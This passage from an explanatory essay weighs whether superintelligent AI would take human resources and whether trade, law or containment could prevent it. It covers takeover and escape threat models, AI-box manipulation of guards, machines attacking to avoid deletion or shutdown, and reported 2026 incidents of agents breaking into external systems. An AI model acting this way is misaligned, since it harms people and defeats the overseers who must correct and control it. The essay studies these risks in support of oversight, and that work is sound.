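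The model also leaves out ownership. Grace points out that AI systems will probably not receive wages, so the money from their work will go to their human owners. A data centre can't outbid a hospital for electricity unless a person or a company agrees to pay, and a government can give the hospital priority. Communities are already opposing new data centres.

She also rewrites the argument for AI catastrophe with corporations in place of machines. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do things no individual can, and gather resources to do more of them. They cause serious harm, but most people don't expect them to wipe out humanity. Grace mentions the possible reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. I think this reply has force, because a company that poisoned all the water would also kill its staff and customers, while a fully automated company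 would lose less by doing so.

Human capacity isn't fixed either, since people can build more power stations and improve their crops. Machines could also increase it, which would make *a*₁₂ negative in the equations. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035 if industry and governments removed the barriers to adopting them. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity the agency expects data centres to use in 2030, though much of the saving would be in fuel rather than electricity.

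Most of these corrections depend on people continuing to decide who gets what, so they apply much less to a machine that could take resources without permission.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on matter and energy

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss that kind of machine in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training will give a superintelligence wants that its developers didn't choose and that don't include human welfare. More matter and energy would help it satisfy those wants, so they expect it to take both, including what people need to live. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if machines use the world's resources without caring about people, "we tend to die as a side effect".

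Even a machine that cared only about something digital, such as proving theorems, would want chips and power stations so that it could prove more theorems. The book's website argues this in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* with the example of plastic spoons. People use spoons because they want to eat, and making the spoons takes factories and chemical plants that hardly any diner thinks about. People also mine copper without loving it.

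Grace gives an example of how two apparently compatible goals can clash. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they compete for it.

Machines could leave people short of food without taking any of it, because waste heat from their industry could ruin harvests. A commenter on the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks the by-products of very fast industrial growth are a likelier danger than a machine blocking Earth's sunlight by surrounding the sun with solar panels. People now use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If machines used sixty times that much from a source such as nuclear fusion, their waste heat would warm the planet by roughly two degrees. At several hundred times current human use,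 farming would fail in many places.

### Is the Earth worth taking?

Nearly all the energy and matter a machine could want in bulk is beyond Earth. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, and Jupiter alone has more than 300 times the Earth's mass. The commenter guesses that killing everyone would increase a machine's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

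But a machine built on Earth would need the Earth's mines and factories to make its first rockets and solar panels, and building them in a way that keeps the planet livable might be slower. The commenter guesses the delay would be something like a month rather than a year. If machines developed as fast as Yudkowsky and his colleagues expect, he adds, the delay would be more like hours or days, so the machine would give up even less by sparing people.

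Yudkowsky replies that a machine wouldn't have a reason to leave sunlight for humans just because it would lose little by doing so. He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault wouldn't miss $77, but he doesn't give that amount to everyone who wants it.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks abundance alone would protect people. But Arnault does give money to things he cares about. After the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, his family and company pledged 200 million euros to rebuild the cathedral, about three million times the sum in Yudkowsky's example. If slight goodwill would be enough to save people, Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that the machine would have none, or that it would care about something that only resembles human welfare, which is a stronger claim than saying its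 values would be wrong.

A machine that cared a little about people would still decide how many resources they got. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a scenario in which a superintelligence looks after humanity as well as possible with the resources it has set aside for this. People would have no way to get a larger share.

Another objection is that a machine's goals might require only limited resources. Getting one window clean, for example, requires very few. Grace adds that gathering resources is worthwhile only if a goal reaches far into the future. A player in a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time getting rich enough to hire a better coach. People rarely plan a century ahead, so companies have little commercial reason to train machines to do so. Taking over would also require a lot of effort. Grace says that she would like some good romance and that controlling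 the universe would probably help, but the effort required makes the idea laughable. A superintelligence would need less effort, though nobody knows how much less.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a machine with many wants would compete for resources if just one of them had no upper limit. Even a machine with a modest goal, such as cleaning a window, could find more to do, because once it was 99.9 percent sure the window was clean it could build more sensors to check. This reply works only if the machine is the kind of relentless maximiser that Grace expects buyers to avoid.

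Even if a machine wanted few resources for itself, its owners might still give it work that uses many. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Total consumption has still risen, partly because people have started using AI for tasks such as making videos, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple written answer.

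### Using people themselves

A machine that used people, rather than just taking the resources they need, might have a reason to keep them alive, but only while they were useful to it.

Yudkowsky is well known for remarking that an AI needn't love or hate you, because you are made of atoms it can use for something else. People would hardly be worth collecting as fuel. A human body holds very roughly 125 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy. Power stations that burned everyone on Earth would generate about 400 terawatt-hours, less than data centres used in 2025. Burning every other living thing as well would release about as much energy as the sun sends to the Earth in a day and a half. The remark makes more sense as a claim about everything people depend on than about their bodies.

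People might be useful for longer as a source of information, either for their unwritten knowledge or as subjects for experiments. But a machine would have to learn each piece of unwritten knowledge only once, such as how a particular old pump behaves in cold weather. Studying humans might stay interesting for centuries, but it wouldn't take eight billion of them. People eradicated smallpox in the 1970s and still keep samples of the virus in two laboratories for research. A machine with a purely scientific interest in humans could similarly keep a small number of them and eliminate the rest.

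A machine's best reason to keep large numbers of people alive would be their labour. People now mine the copper, run the chip factories and replace the broken fans, so a machine that killed them would soon stop running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep running and increasing in number if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks that point is close. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks it may never come. They disagree partly about how soon robots will have good enough hands and how much factory work depends on knowledge people pick up on the job.

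If Lee is right, machines will go on needing people, though perhaps not all of them. A chip factory needs engineers, and the engineers need farmers and doctors, but a machine with no other interest in people would have little use for anyone too old or ill to work. If Cotra is right, machines could stop needing people within the lifetime of most people now alive. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. Tractors and lorries then took over the work, and by 1960 about 3 million were left. Farmers stopped breeding them because a tractor did the job for less, not because they disliked horses. People, too, might have nothing left to sell to machines that were better at every job.

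## Would trade and law keep machines from taking what humans have?

Unlike apes, or the horses that tractors replaced, people own nearly everything a machine would need, can sell it, and have courts and police to enforce their agreements. A machine that wanted copper or electricity might therefore find it easier to buy them than to fight for them, even if it cared nothing for people. How much this would protect people depends on what they would have left to sell and on whether anyone could make a powerful machine keep its side of a deal.

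### Trading with a better worker

People can sell their work even to someone who does everything better than they do. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 loaves or 100 shirts, and a person can make 1 loaf or 2 shirts. The machine gives up one loaf for each shirt it makes, while the person gives up only half a loaf, so the person has a comparative advantage in shirts.

If the two trade shirts at three-quarters of a loaf each, the person can spend an hour sewing 2 shirts and swap them for 1.5 loaves, instead of baking 1. The machine gets the 2 shirts for 1.5 loaves, when sewing them itself would have meant baking 2 fewer loaves. Both gain at any rate between half a loaf and a whole loaf per shirt, so the person can get up to 2 loaves for an hour's work.

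Making the machine a thousand times faster at both jobs wouldn't lower that limit, because it would still give up one loaf for each shirt it made. If it became 10 times faster only at baking, it would give up 10 loaves for each shirt, and the person could earn up to 20 loaves an hour.

But the machine gains very little. At the agreed price, it saves half a loaf, which it could bake in 18 seconds. If explaining the pattern and checking the seams takes longer than that, the machine is better off making the shirts itself. For a machine a thousand times faster, the limit would be less than a fiftieth of a second.

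The economics writer Noah Smith thinks comparative advantage could keep most people in well-paid work even if AI becomes better than humans at every job. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because his own time is worth more when he spends it on deals.

The investor is short of time, but an AI system can copy itself, so Smith expects it to be short of computing power instead. In an example he reposted on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, an AI using a fixed amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in a medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. With the same computing power, the AI could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. The human should therefore see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it.

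### When a worker can't pay the rent

A person who sews shirts needs food, heating and somewhere to live. Suppose supporting them for each hour of work takes land and energy that a machine's owner could use to make 1.2 loaves. The owner would pay up to 1.2 loaves for that land and energy, and the person, who earns 1.5, can pay that and survive. If better machines could make 5 loaves from the same land and energy, the price would rise to about 5. The person can't earn more than 2, so the owner would outbid them and they would starve, even though they would still have a comparative advantage in shirts.

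A person who owned the land would be much better off, because they could keep what they needed and rent out the rest at the new, higher price. People who have only their work to sell face the danger first.

Horses, too, had only their labor to offer. Smith accepts that pulling things remained their comparative advantage after motor vehicles arrived, and notes that their food was becoming cheaper. But they also needed city land for stables and people to look after them, and both had become more valuable for other purposes.

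Smith distinguishes computing power, which humans don't need, from energy, which they do. If computing power is the main limit on AI, machines' owners have a reason to leave a lot of work to people. If energy is the limit, the owners may bid up its price until people can't afford fuel or food. Markets have sometimes had similar effects. Smith mentions the Colorado River, where large farms use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

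He expects governments to step in before people starve, and in the 2026 repost he calls for laws to stop data centers from taking too much land and energy. He also doubts that energy alone will set the limit, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years for reasons that have little to do with energy prices.

A reader asked whether AI might become so cheap that comparative advantage stopped mattering. Smith answered that a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI, so using it for lesser jobs would mean giving up more and more value. Steve Newman, another writer on AI, objects in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that economic models make simplifying assumptions that may fail in a world full of strong AI.

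One such assumption is that computing power stays scarce. When a chip earns more than it costs, companies have a reason to build more chips, which pushes the price of AI's work down towards the cost of making and running one more chip. If an extra AI medical appointment costs $3 to provide, few patients will pay a human doctor much more than $3 for an equally good one. Smith's reply works only while something other than demand, such as the cost of chip factories, limits the supply of chips. Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how the two sides share the gains from trade, according to an article on Econlib.

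Comparative advantage shows that humans would probably always have something to offer, but not that they would earn enough to live on. It also compares trade only with having no dealings at all, and a machine might gain more by taking what it wanted than by trading for it.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect machines to take rather than trade often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks they misunderstand why, because ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as clearing pipes, mending cracks inside walls and chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so people could hire them for roughly $5 a day in sugar. She thinks the ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for that amount, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

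People couldn't force ants to do this work. Grace thinks people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what needs doing or what the ants would get in return. An ant might also be unable to keep a promise it made five minutes earlier.

Where people can communicate with a wild animal, they sometimes do something close to trading with it. Honey hunters in northern Mozambique use a special call to attract a bird, the greater honeyguide, which leads them to bees' nests. The hunters take the honey and the bird eats the wax. The hunters can't take the bird's knowledge by force, but they can reward it for leading them to the nests.

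Grace concludes that humans don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them, and that this obstacle doesn't apply between people and machines. People can also understand a price and remember an agreement. They wouldn't need to understand everything a superintelligence was thinking to trade with it. Even an offer as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful in dealing with ants if they could understand it.

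Two other differences are less reassuring. Ants can do things that humans can't, whereas machines may eventually do everything that humans can. Grace accepts that people would then be less useful to machines than talking ants would be to people, but she adds that machines might become powerful well before then. Ants also own almost nothing worth stealing, while people hold mines, farmland and power stations that a strong enough machine could seize.

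Being able to talk to workers doesn't guarantee that someone will pay them. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved and valued their work highly, but took it by force. Workers get paid partly because they can refuse, leave or ask a court for help.

### Why both sides might attack

AI systems currently have no legal protection from people, which could make them more dangerous. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans would be safer if capable AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. The proposal depends only on whether a machine pursues goals and responds to incentives, not on whether it can feel.

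The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider machines of roughly human ability that might win a fight with people but could not be sure of it. The law would treat such a machine as a company's property. If the machine's goals overlapped with the company's by 40 percent, and a replacement's goals would overlap by 80 percent, the company would want to switch the machine off or reprogram it, and the police would support the company. A machine that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

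Neither side would have much reason to hold back once it attacked, since a weakened opponent could recover and retaliate. Salib and Goldstein represent the choice with the following payoffs, with the machines' payoff first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Machines leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

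If humans attack, the machines get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the machines get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. The machines get more by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back.

The numbers are invented, but only their order matters. They are based on the assumption that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation could instead be, for example, a game in which each side attacks only if it expects the other to attack.

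Threatening machines with punishment wouldn't help much, because a machine that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A peace treaty wouldn't help either, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

Humans could instead promise not to delete machines while still making them work. In one version, obedient machines get 1,500 and humans get 3,500, so neither side gains by changing its own choice. But the machines' gain comes out of the humans' share, which gives humans a reason to break the promise later.

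This arrangement is also fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the machines more than 1,000 to discourage rebellion while keeping more than 3,000 for themselves, and there wouldn't be enough to do both.

### How trade could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein put their hope in ordinary business deals, which benefit both sides. A machine might design a vaccine in exchange for computer time to use as it likes. If either side cheats, the other can sue, because the dispute is small enough for a court to handle.

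In the paper's example, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful attack. An attack would also end any further trade, so both sides do better by keeping the peace as long as each expects the other to keep trading.

The calculation gives future deals the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing the future less would generally just increase the number of deals needed, but it can also mean that no number of deals is enough. If each deal is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the value of attacking. In their example, trade beats an attack only if the drop in value from each deal to the next is less than 0.06 percent.

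A patient machine making thousands of deals a day could easily meet that condition, but a machine that expected humans to cancel its rights next year might not.

Even with trade, both sides might attack out of fear. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a machine does better to cooperate when it thinks the chance that humans will cooperate is above one in six. That threshold rises to one in two if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 99.9 percent if it is worth 5,001.

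Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before machines become dangerous, to build trust. People would be giving up control they could have profited from, which would make their promise more believable. Salib and Goldstein would not give machines a right to privacy, unlimited copying or self-improvement without oversight, because these could quickly upset the balance of power.

Research on human conflict gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914. All these cases involve humans, who expected to keep needing food, customers and neighbours.

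Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. One worry is that a machine with rights would be harder to switch off. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes making an AI the permanent legal owner of its weights and of the computers it needs to exist, which could make an emergency shutdown unlawful.

Other legal scholars think rights and an off switch can coexist. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that an AI, unlike a person, can go offline temporarily without permanent harm. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes reconciling AI rights with safety through due process and by balancing competing rights. But a machine might still resist a temporary shutdown if it had an urgent deadline or expected to be retrained.

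### A machine that could win cheaply

The case for peaceful trade weakens as one side becomes more certain of victory. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of the world's resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than that.

Now suppose the machines would win 99 times out of 100 and the war would destroy only 1 percent of the total. Fighting would be worth about 98 percent of the total to the machines and about 1 percent to humans. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but it would give humans at most about 2 percent. Humans might live comfortably on that if machines had made the world vastly richer, but the machines would decide most of what happened in it.

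If machines were certain to win a conflict with humans without losing anything, and had nothing to gain from trade, humans would have no bargaining power. Salib and Goldstein accept that humans would then die whether or not the machines had rights.

They think a machine would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. Even if humans were losing, they could destroy things the machine wanted, perhaps by crippling the factories that make advanced chips. The machine might also still want human labour. In one of their examples, a machine that wants only to discover prime numbers hires people to maintain its computers, because using its own computing power for repairs would mean finding fewer primes. But if it is short of energy rather than chips, it has a reason to seize the power stations and let the people die.

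Granting rights could also help a machine become strong enough to win a conflict with humans. It could trade peacefully for years, grow rich, and attack once it had little to fear. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights. For example, machines might have to disclose how they use their computing power and face heavy penalties if they increased their abilities without permission. But a penalty deters a machine only if it expects the court to still have power over it when the case is heard.

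Trade may not keep the peace if both sides can predict when it will end. If humans and machines know that machines will stop needing human work in ten years, neither has much reason to stay peaceful on the last day, so each may decide to attack before the other does. Salib and Goldstein's model avoids this problem because it has no fixed end date, but real machines might be able to predict one.

### A law that machines also need

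Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks law could protect people even if they had little to sell. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, he compared living among much more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people mainly need their neighbours to respect property rights, not to share their values or want their work.

Powerful machines might respect human property rights because they need the same law to deal with one another. If some machines seized human property, others might worry that theirs would be next. *Against Coercion* similarly argues that AI systems would benefit from a social contract partly because it would protect them from each other.

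Machines' need for property law among themselves is a better reason for hope than their need for human labour, because it could last after people had stopped being useful. But it depends on there being many machines with different interests and roughly equal strength. A single dominant machine, or millions of copies that shared one goal, would have much less need for property law.

The strong can also agree on a law that leaves out the weak. By the 1830s the Cherokee had a written constitution, farms and a newspaper. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. The US government forced them out anyway, and thousands died on the journey west in 1838 and 1839. Meanwhile, American settlers continued to enforce contracts and property rights among themselves.

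Retired people have some protection because they can vote and because younger people expect to be old one day. Humans might lack these protections, since no machine expects to become human. Hanson's argument would be stronger if human and machine property were hard to separate. If people and machines owned shares in the same companies, for instance, it would be difficult to take the humans' shares without alarming everyone who did business with those companies.

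### Losing influence without a fight

Humans could also lose control even if every machine obeyed the law. In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that economies, governments and culture serve people partly because they depend on people to keep them running. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions could go on working while responding less and less to what people want.

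Humans could lose power to machines even if no machine attacked them or had a drive to survive. A company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors had done so. A government might come to rely on taxes from automated companies because few people still earned wages. Each decision could be legal and sensible at the time, but together they might leave people with little power to reverse them.

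Human losses in one area could make losses in another more likely. Companies with few human workers could use their wealth to influence politicians, and AI-produced news and entertainment could shape what voters want. Governments with automated forces would also have less to fear from their citizens, because those forces might carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners collapsed within days, partly because troops were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament.

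One reply is that people's work may remain valuable, as Smith argues, so institutions would still need them. Another comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who doubted that humans would lose control in this way if AI systems reliably did what their users intended and making them reliable cost little. People with votes or money wouldn't have to understand everything themselves, because their own AI systems could look after their interests and warn them when they were losing influence.

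This is a strong reply for people who still have votes that count or property to manage, but it offers less to those who have neither. It also doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Loyal AIs might correctly advise every factory owner that keeping human managers would bankrupt the company. To keep human managers, the owners would need a law that applied to all of them, and their country would then have to worry about rivals without such a law.

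Governments don't necessarily abandon people they no longer depend on for money. Some states with large oil revenues give their citizens little say, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered a major oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that countries should secure people's political rights before AI replaces much of their work.

Switching off a single dangerous machine would do little to reverse this kind of disempowerment, because by then people might rely on thousands of obedient systems for food, electricity and medical care, and have no practical way to manage without them.

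## Would containment and careful guarding be enough?

People could limit what a machine can reach instead of depending on its goodwill or its respect for property. They could run it on computers with no outside connection, give it only the tools a job requires, or have staff watch it and cut the power if it misbehaves. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces Bostrom's list of such methods, which also includes slow hardware, control over a reward the machine wants, and tripwires that shut it down automatically. Most of these methods, if they worked at all, would work even on a machine with bad values, which makes them attractive while nobody can check a model's values.

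### What the guards have on their side

Prisons hold many people who are as clever as their guards, and nearly all of them stay until they are released. The guards don't need to be smarter, because they have walls, keys, radios and a police force outside. A perfect chess player would beat Magnus Carlsen from an equal start, but would lose to him if it began with only a king and two pawns.

In some ways a machine is easier to guard than a person. It needs electricity and working chips, and people own both. An escaped prisoner can hide in a barn, but a large AI model can run only on powerful computers, and whoever pays for them might notice it there. Guards can also pause a program, record everything it does, or restore last week's copy. They can test the same copy in thousands of invented situations to see what it does when escape seems possible, though this could be cruel if the machine had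 feelings.

Manuel Alfonseca, a Spanish computer scientist, doubts that anyone could fully control a machine even if it were only as intelligent as a person. He asked whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances (Yuan, 2021). Prisons can't do that, but a town can live with an occasional escape because the police usually catch the prisoner, who can do only so much damage in the meantime. The comparison with prisons is reassuring only if people could also catch an escaped machine.

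### How the guards could lose

Guards can block only the ways out that somebody has thought of. Prison architects can learn from centuries of escapes, but people planned all of them. A machine much more capable than its guards might find a way out that no person would look for.

The guards also have to listen to the machine, because a company builds an intelligent machine for its answers, and every answer could influence the person who reads it. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this by playing a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who were sure they wouldn't let it out. The first two let him out. He played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two, and he never published the conversations. Five games between people are weak evidence about a superintelligence, but they show that some confident guards give in to an ordinary human. A real machine could also offer much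 more than he could, such as a treatment for a guard's sick child. Requiring several people to agree before releasing the machine would help.

Guarding also has to work everywhere. Suppose ten organisations each keep a dangerous machine, and each has a 99 percent chance of containing it for a year. The chance that all ten succeed that year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Over ten years it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so at least one escape is more likely than not. If each organisation's yearly chance rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of ten years without an escape is about 90 percent.

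The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody learns from them. It also leaves out what happens after an escape. If guards can recapture the machine, an early escape might help, because other organisations could fix the same weakness. But if they can't, even the 10 percent risk in the better case is far too high.

### A machine that only answers questions

One way to limit a machine without making it useless is to let it answer questions but do nothing else. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this kind of AI, which they called an oracle, in *Thinking inside the box*. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

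An oracle becomes more useful as people let more out of the box and act on it with less checking, and both changes also make it more dangerous:

| What leaves the box | What people gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Very little, while the box holds |
| Only "yes" or "no" | Help choosing between plans they already have | A false answer steers the choice |
| Answers that people can check, such as mathematical proofs | New knowledge they need not take on trust | Little, if they really do check |
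| Advice that they can't fully check, such as an economic policy | Help with their hardest problems | The advice has a purpose they don't see |
| Actions, through tools | Finished work | The machine acts before anyone looks |

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the first row with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. A superintelligence that nobody could communicate with would be expensive to run and of no use to anyone.

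Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has proposed restricting a confined AI to yes-or-no answers, so that it has less opportunity to manipulate anyone. This limits how much information each answer can carry, but not the total over many answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a list of more than a million. A team that asked enough questions to arrive at a new drug would still have let the AI design it, only more slowly.

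The third row is the most promising. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so it doesn't matter whether the machine that wrote it was trustworthy. But many of the answers people want most are harder to check. A drug may have side effects that appear only after ten years. People can run trials, as they do for drugs that humans design, but the trials would use up much of the time the machine had saved.

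An oracle's prediction can also affect whether it comes true. If an oracle predicted that a bank would fail and the prediction leaked, customers would withdraw their money, which might make the bank fail. An oracle trained to make accurate predictions could learn to favor predictions that come true because people hear them.

Restricting a machine to answering questions also doesn't limit the goals it might have. An oracle with the goal of answering correctly would do better with more computing power, and it would have the same reason as the coffee robot to stay on. If users carry out an oracle's instructions line by line, it differs little from an agent. Customers have mostly wanted agents anyway. Early chatbots resembled oracles, but companies now sell systems that send emails and run code on their own.

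### What the computability proof rules out

Guards could relax if they could reliably test whether a machine was harmless before letting it out. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no single test can do this for every possible program. Newspapers widely reported the result as proof that nobody could control a superintelligence.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can do this. The usual argument supposes that such a procedure exists. Somebody could then write a program that applies the procedure to itself and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping otherwise. The prediction is wrong either way, so the procedure can't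 exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues connect halting to harm as follows:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Running *T* in isolation hurts nobody.
2. Write a second program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and, if that ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
4. Suppose a test called Harm could tell, for every program and input, whether running it would hurt people. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would then reveal whether *T* halts on *I*.
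5. No procedure can reveal that for every *T* and *I*, so no such test exists.

For example, *T* could work through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to prove that no such number exists. HaltHarm eventually does harm if there is one and is harmless otherwise, so a universal test for harm would have to settle this question and countless others like it.

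To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program, that its input is as complicated as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. Predicting what the machine will do then includes predicting what every other program will do.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no procedure can identify, for all programs, which ones have a given property. But engineers want to know about the particular program in front of them. Anyone who reads a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops can see that it is harmless. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet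 schoolchildren learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem.

The Cambridge researchers also reject the added assumption that the machine would run arbitrary programs. People's problems aren't arbitrary, so a machine could outperform people at everything they do without running such programs, and engineers could build it not to run them.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard it is to predict what a program will do. A busy beaver is a tiny program that, of all programs its size, makes the most marks on a tape before stopping, and no general method can identify all of them. In an earlier version of their paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted that nobody yet knew whether about 40 programs with only five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the last of them and proved that the best known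 five-state program, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the busy beaver for that size. So people can prove things about individual programs even where a general test is impossible. But this took decades for programs with five states, and a large AI model contains hundreds of billions of numbers.

The theorem also permits a cautious rule, which is to run a program only if somebody has proved it harmless. If the proofs are sound, this rule never lets a harmful program through. It also refuses many harmless ones, quite possibly including the program that searches the even numbers. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" only if some strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise, and the impossibility comes from demanding both. Regulators already apply a one-sided rule to medicines, keeping each one off the market until its maker has shown that it is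 safe enough, and some harmless drugs surely never reach patients as a result.

The cautious rule is hard to apply because nobody knows how to write such a proof for a modern AI model. "Harms humans" is not a mathematical condition, and a proof would have to cover everything the model might meet in the world. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, has had its successes in areas such as train scheduling and operating systems. Engineers might do better to prove something about the box that contains the model. A short program that passes messages in and out is much easier to analyse than the model itself, although a proof about that program would not rule out an employee physically carrying something out.

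Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests are possible, with an error rate that could be as small as anyone liked but never zero. In 2016 they had observed that people run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, and that no phone has yet started a nuclear war. They didn't think it obvious that a superintelligence would be as safe in practice. Their theorem can't settle that because it doesn't show whether the error rate would be closer to one in a trillion, which most people would accept, or one in ten, which nobody should.

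### Agents outside their limits in 2026

In 2026, agents from several developers reached external computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of admissions of similar incidents afterwards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

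California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he called the attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. If the company was careless, a more careful one could have contained the same agents, but if every laboratory has the problem, the usual kind of care isn't enough. Both explanations are discouraging, because companies like these would be guarding any superintelligence, and the agents that got out in 2026 were far from superintelligent.

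OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control of the affected systems, so an escape need not be final. This is some evidence that guards can recover from mistakes, at least with machines at this level.

### Pauses and inspectors

In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays, and that the company estimated the extra monitoring required about 20 percent more computing for the work it covered. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That is fast for a human organisation, but an AI agent can do a great deal in half an hour.

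In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, fixed the flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, said they had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

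A company that profits from a machine it guards has a reason to judge its own safeguards favorably, so outsiders have asked to inspect them. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its conclusions. Anthropic says it arranged this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine.

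OpenAI then made agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will examine the company's largest training run of one type and how well the company monitors it. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

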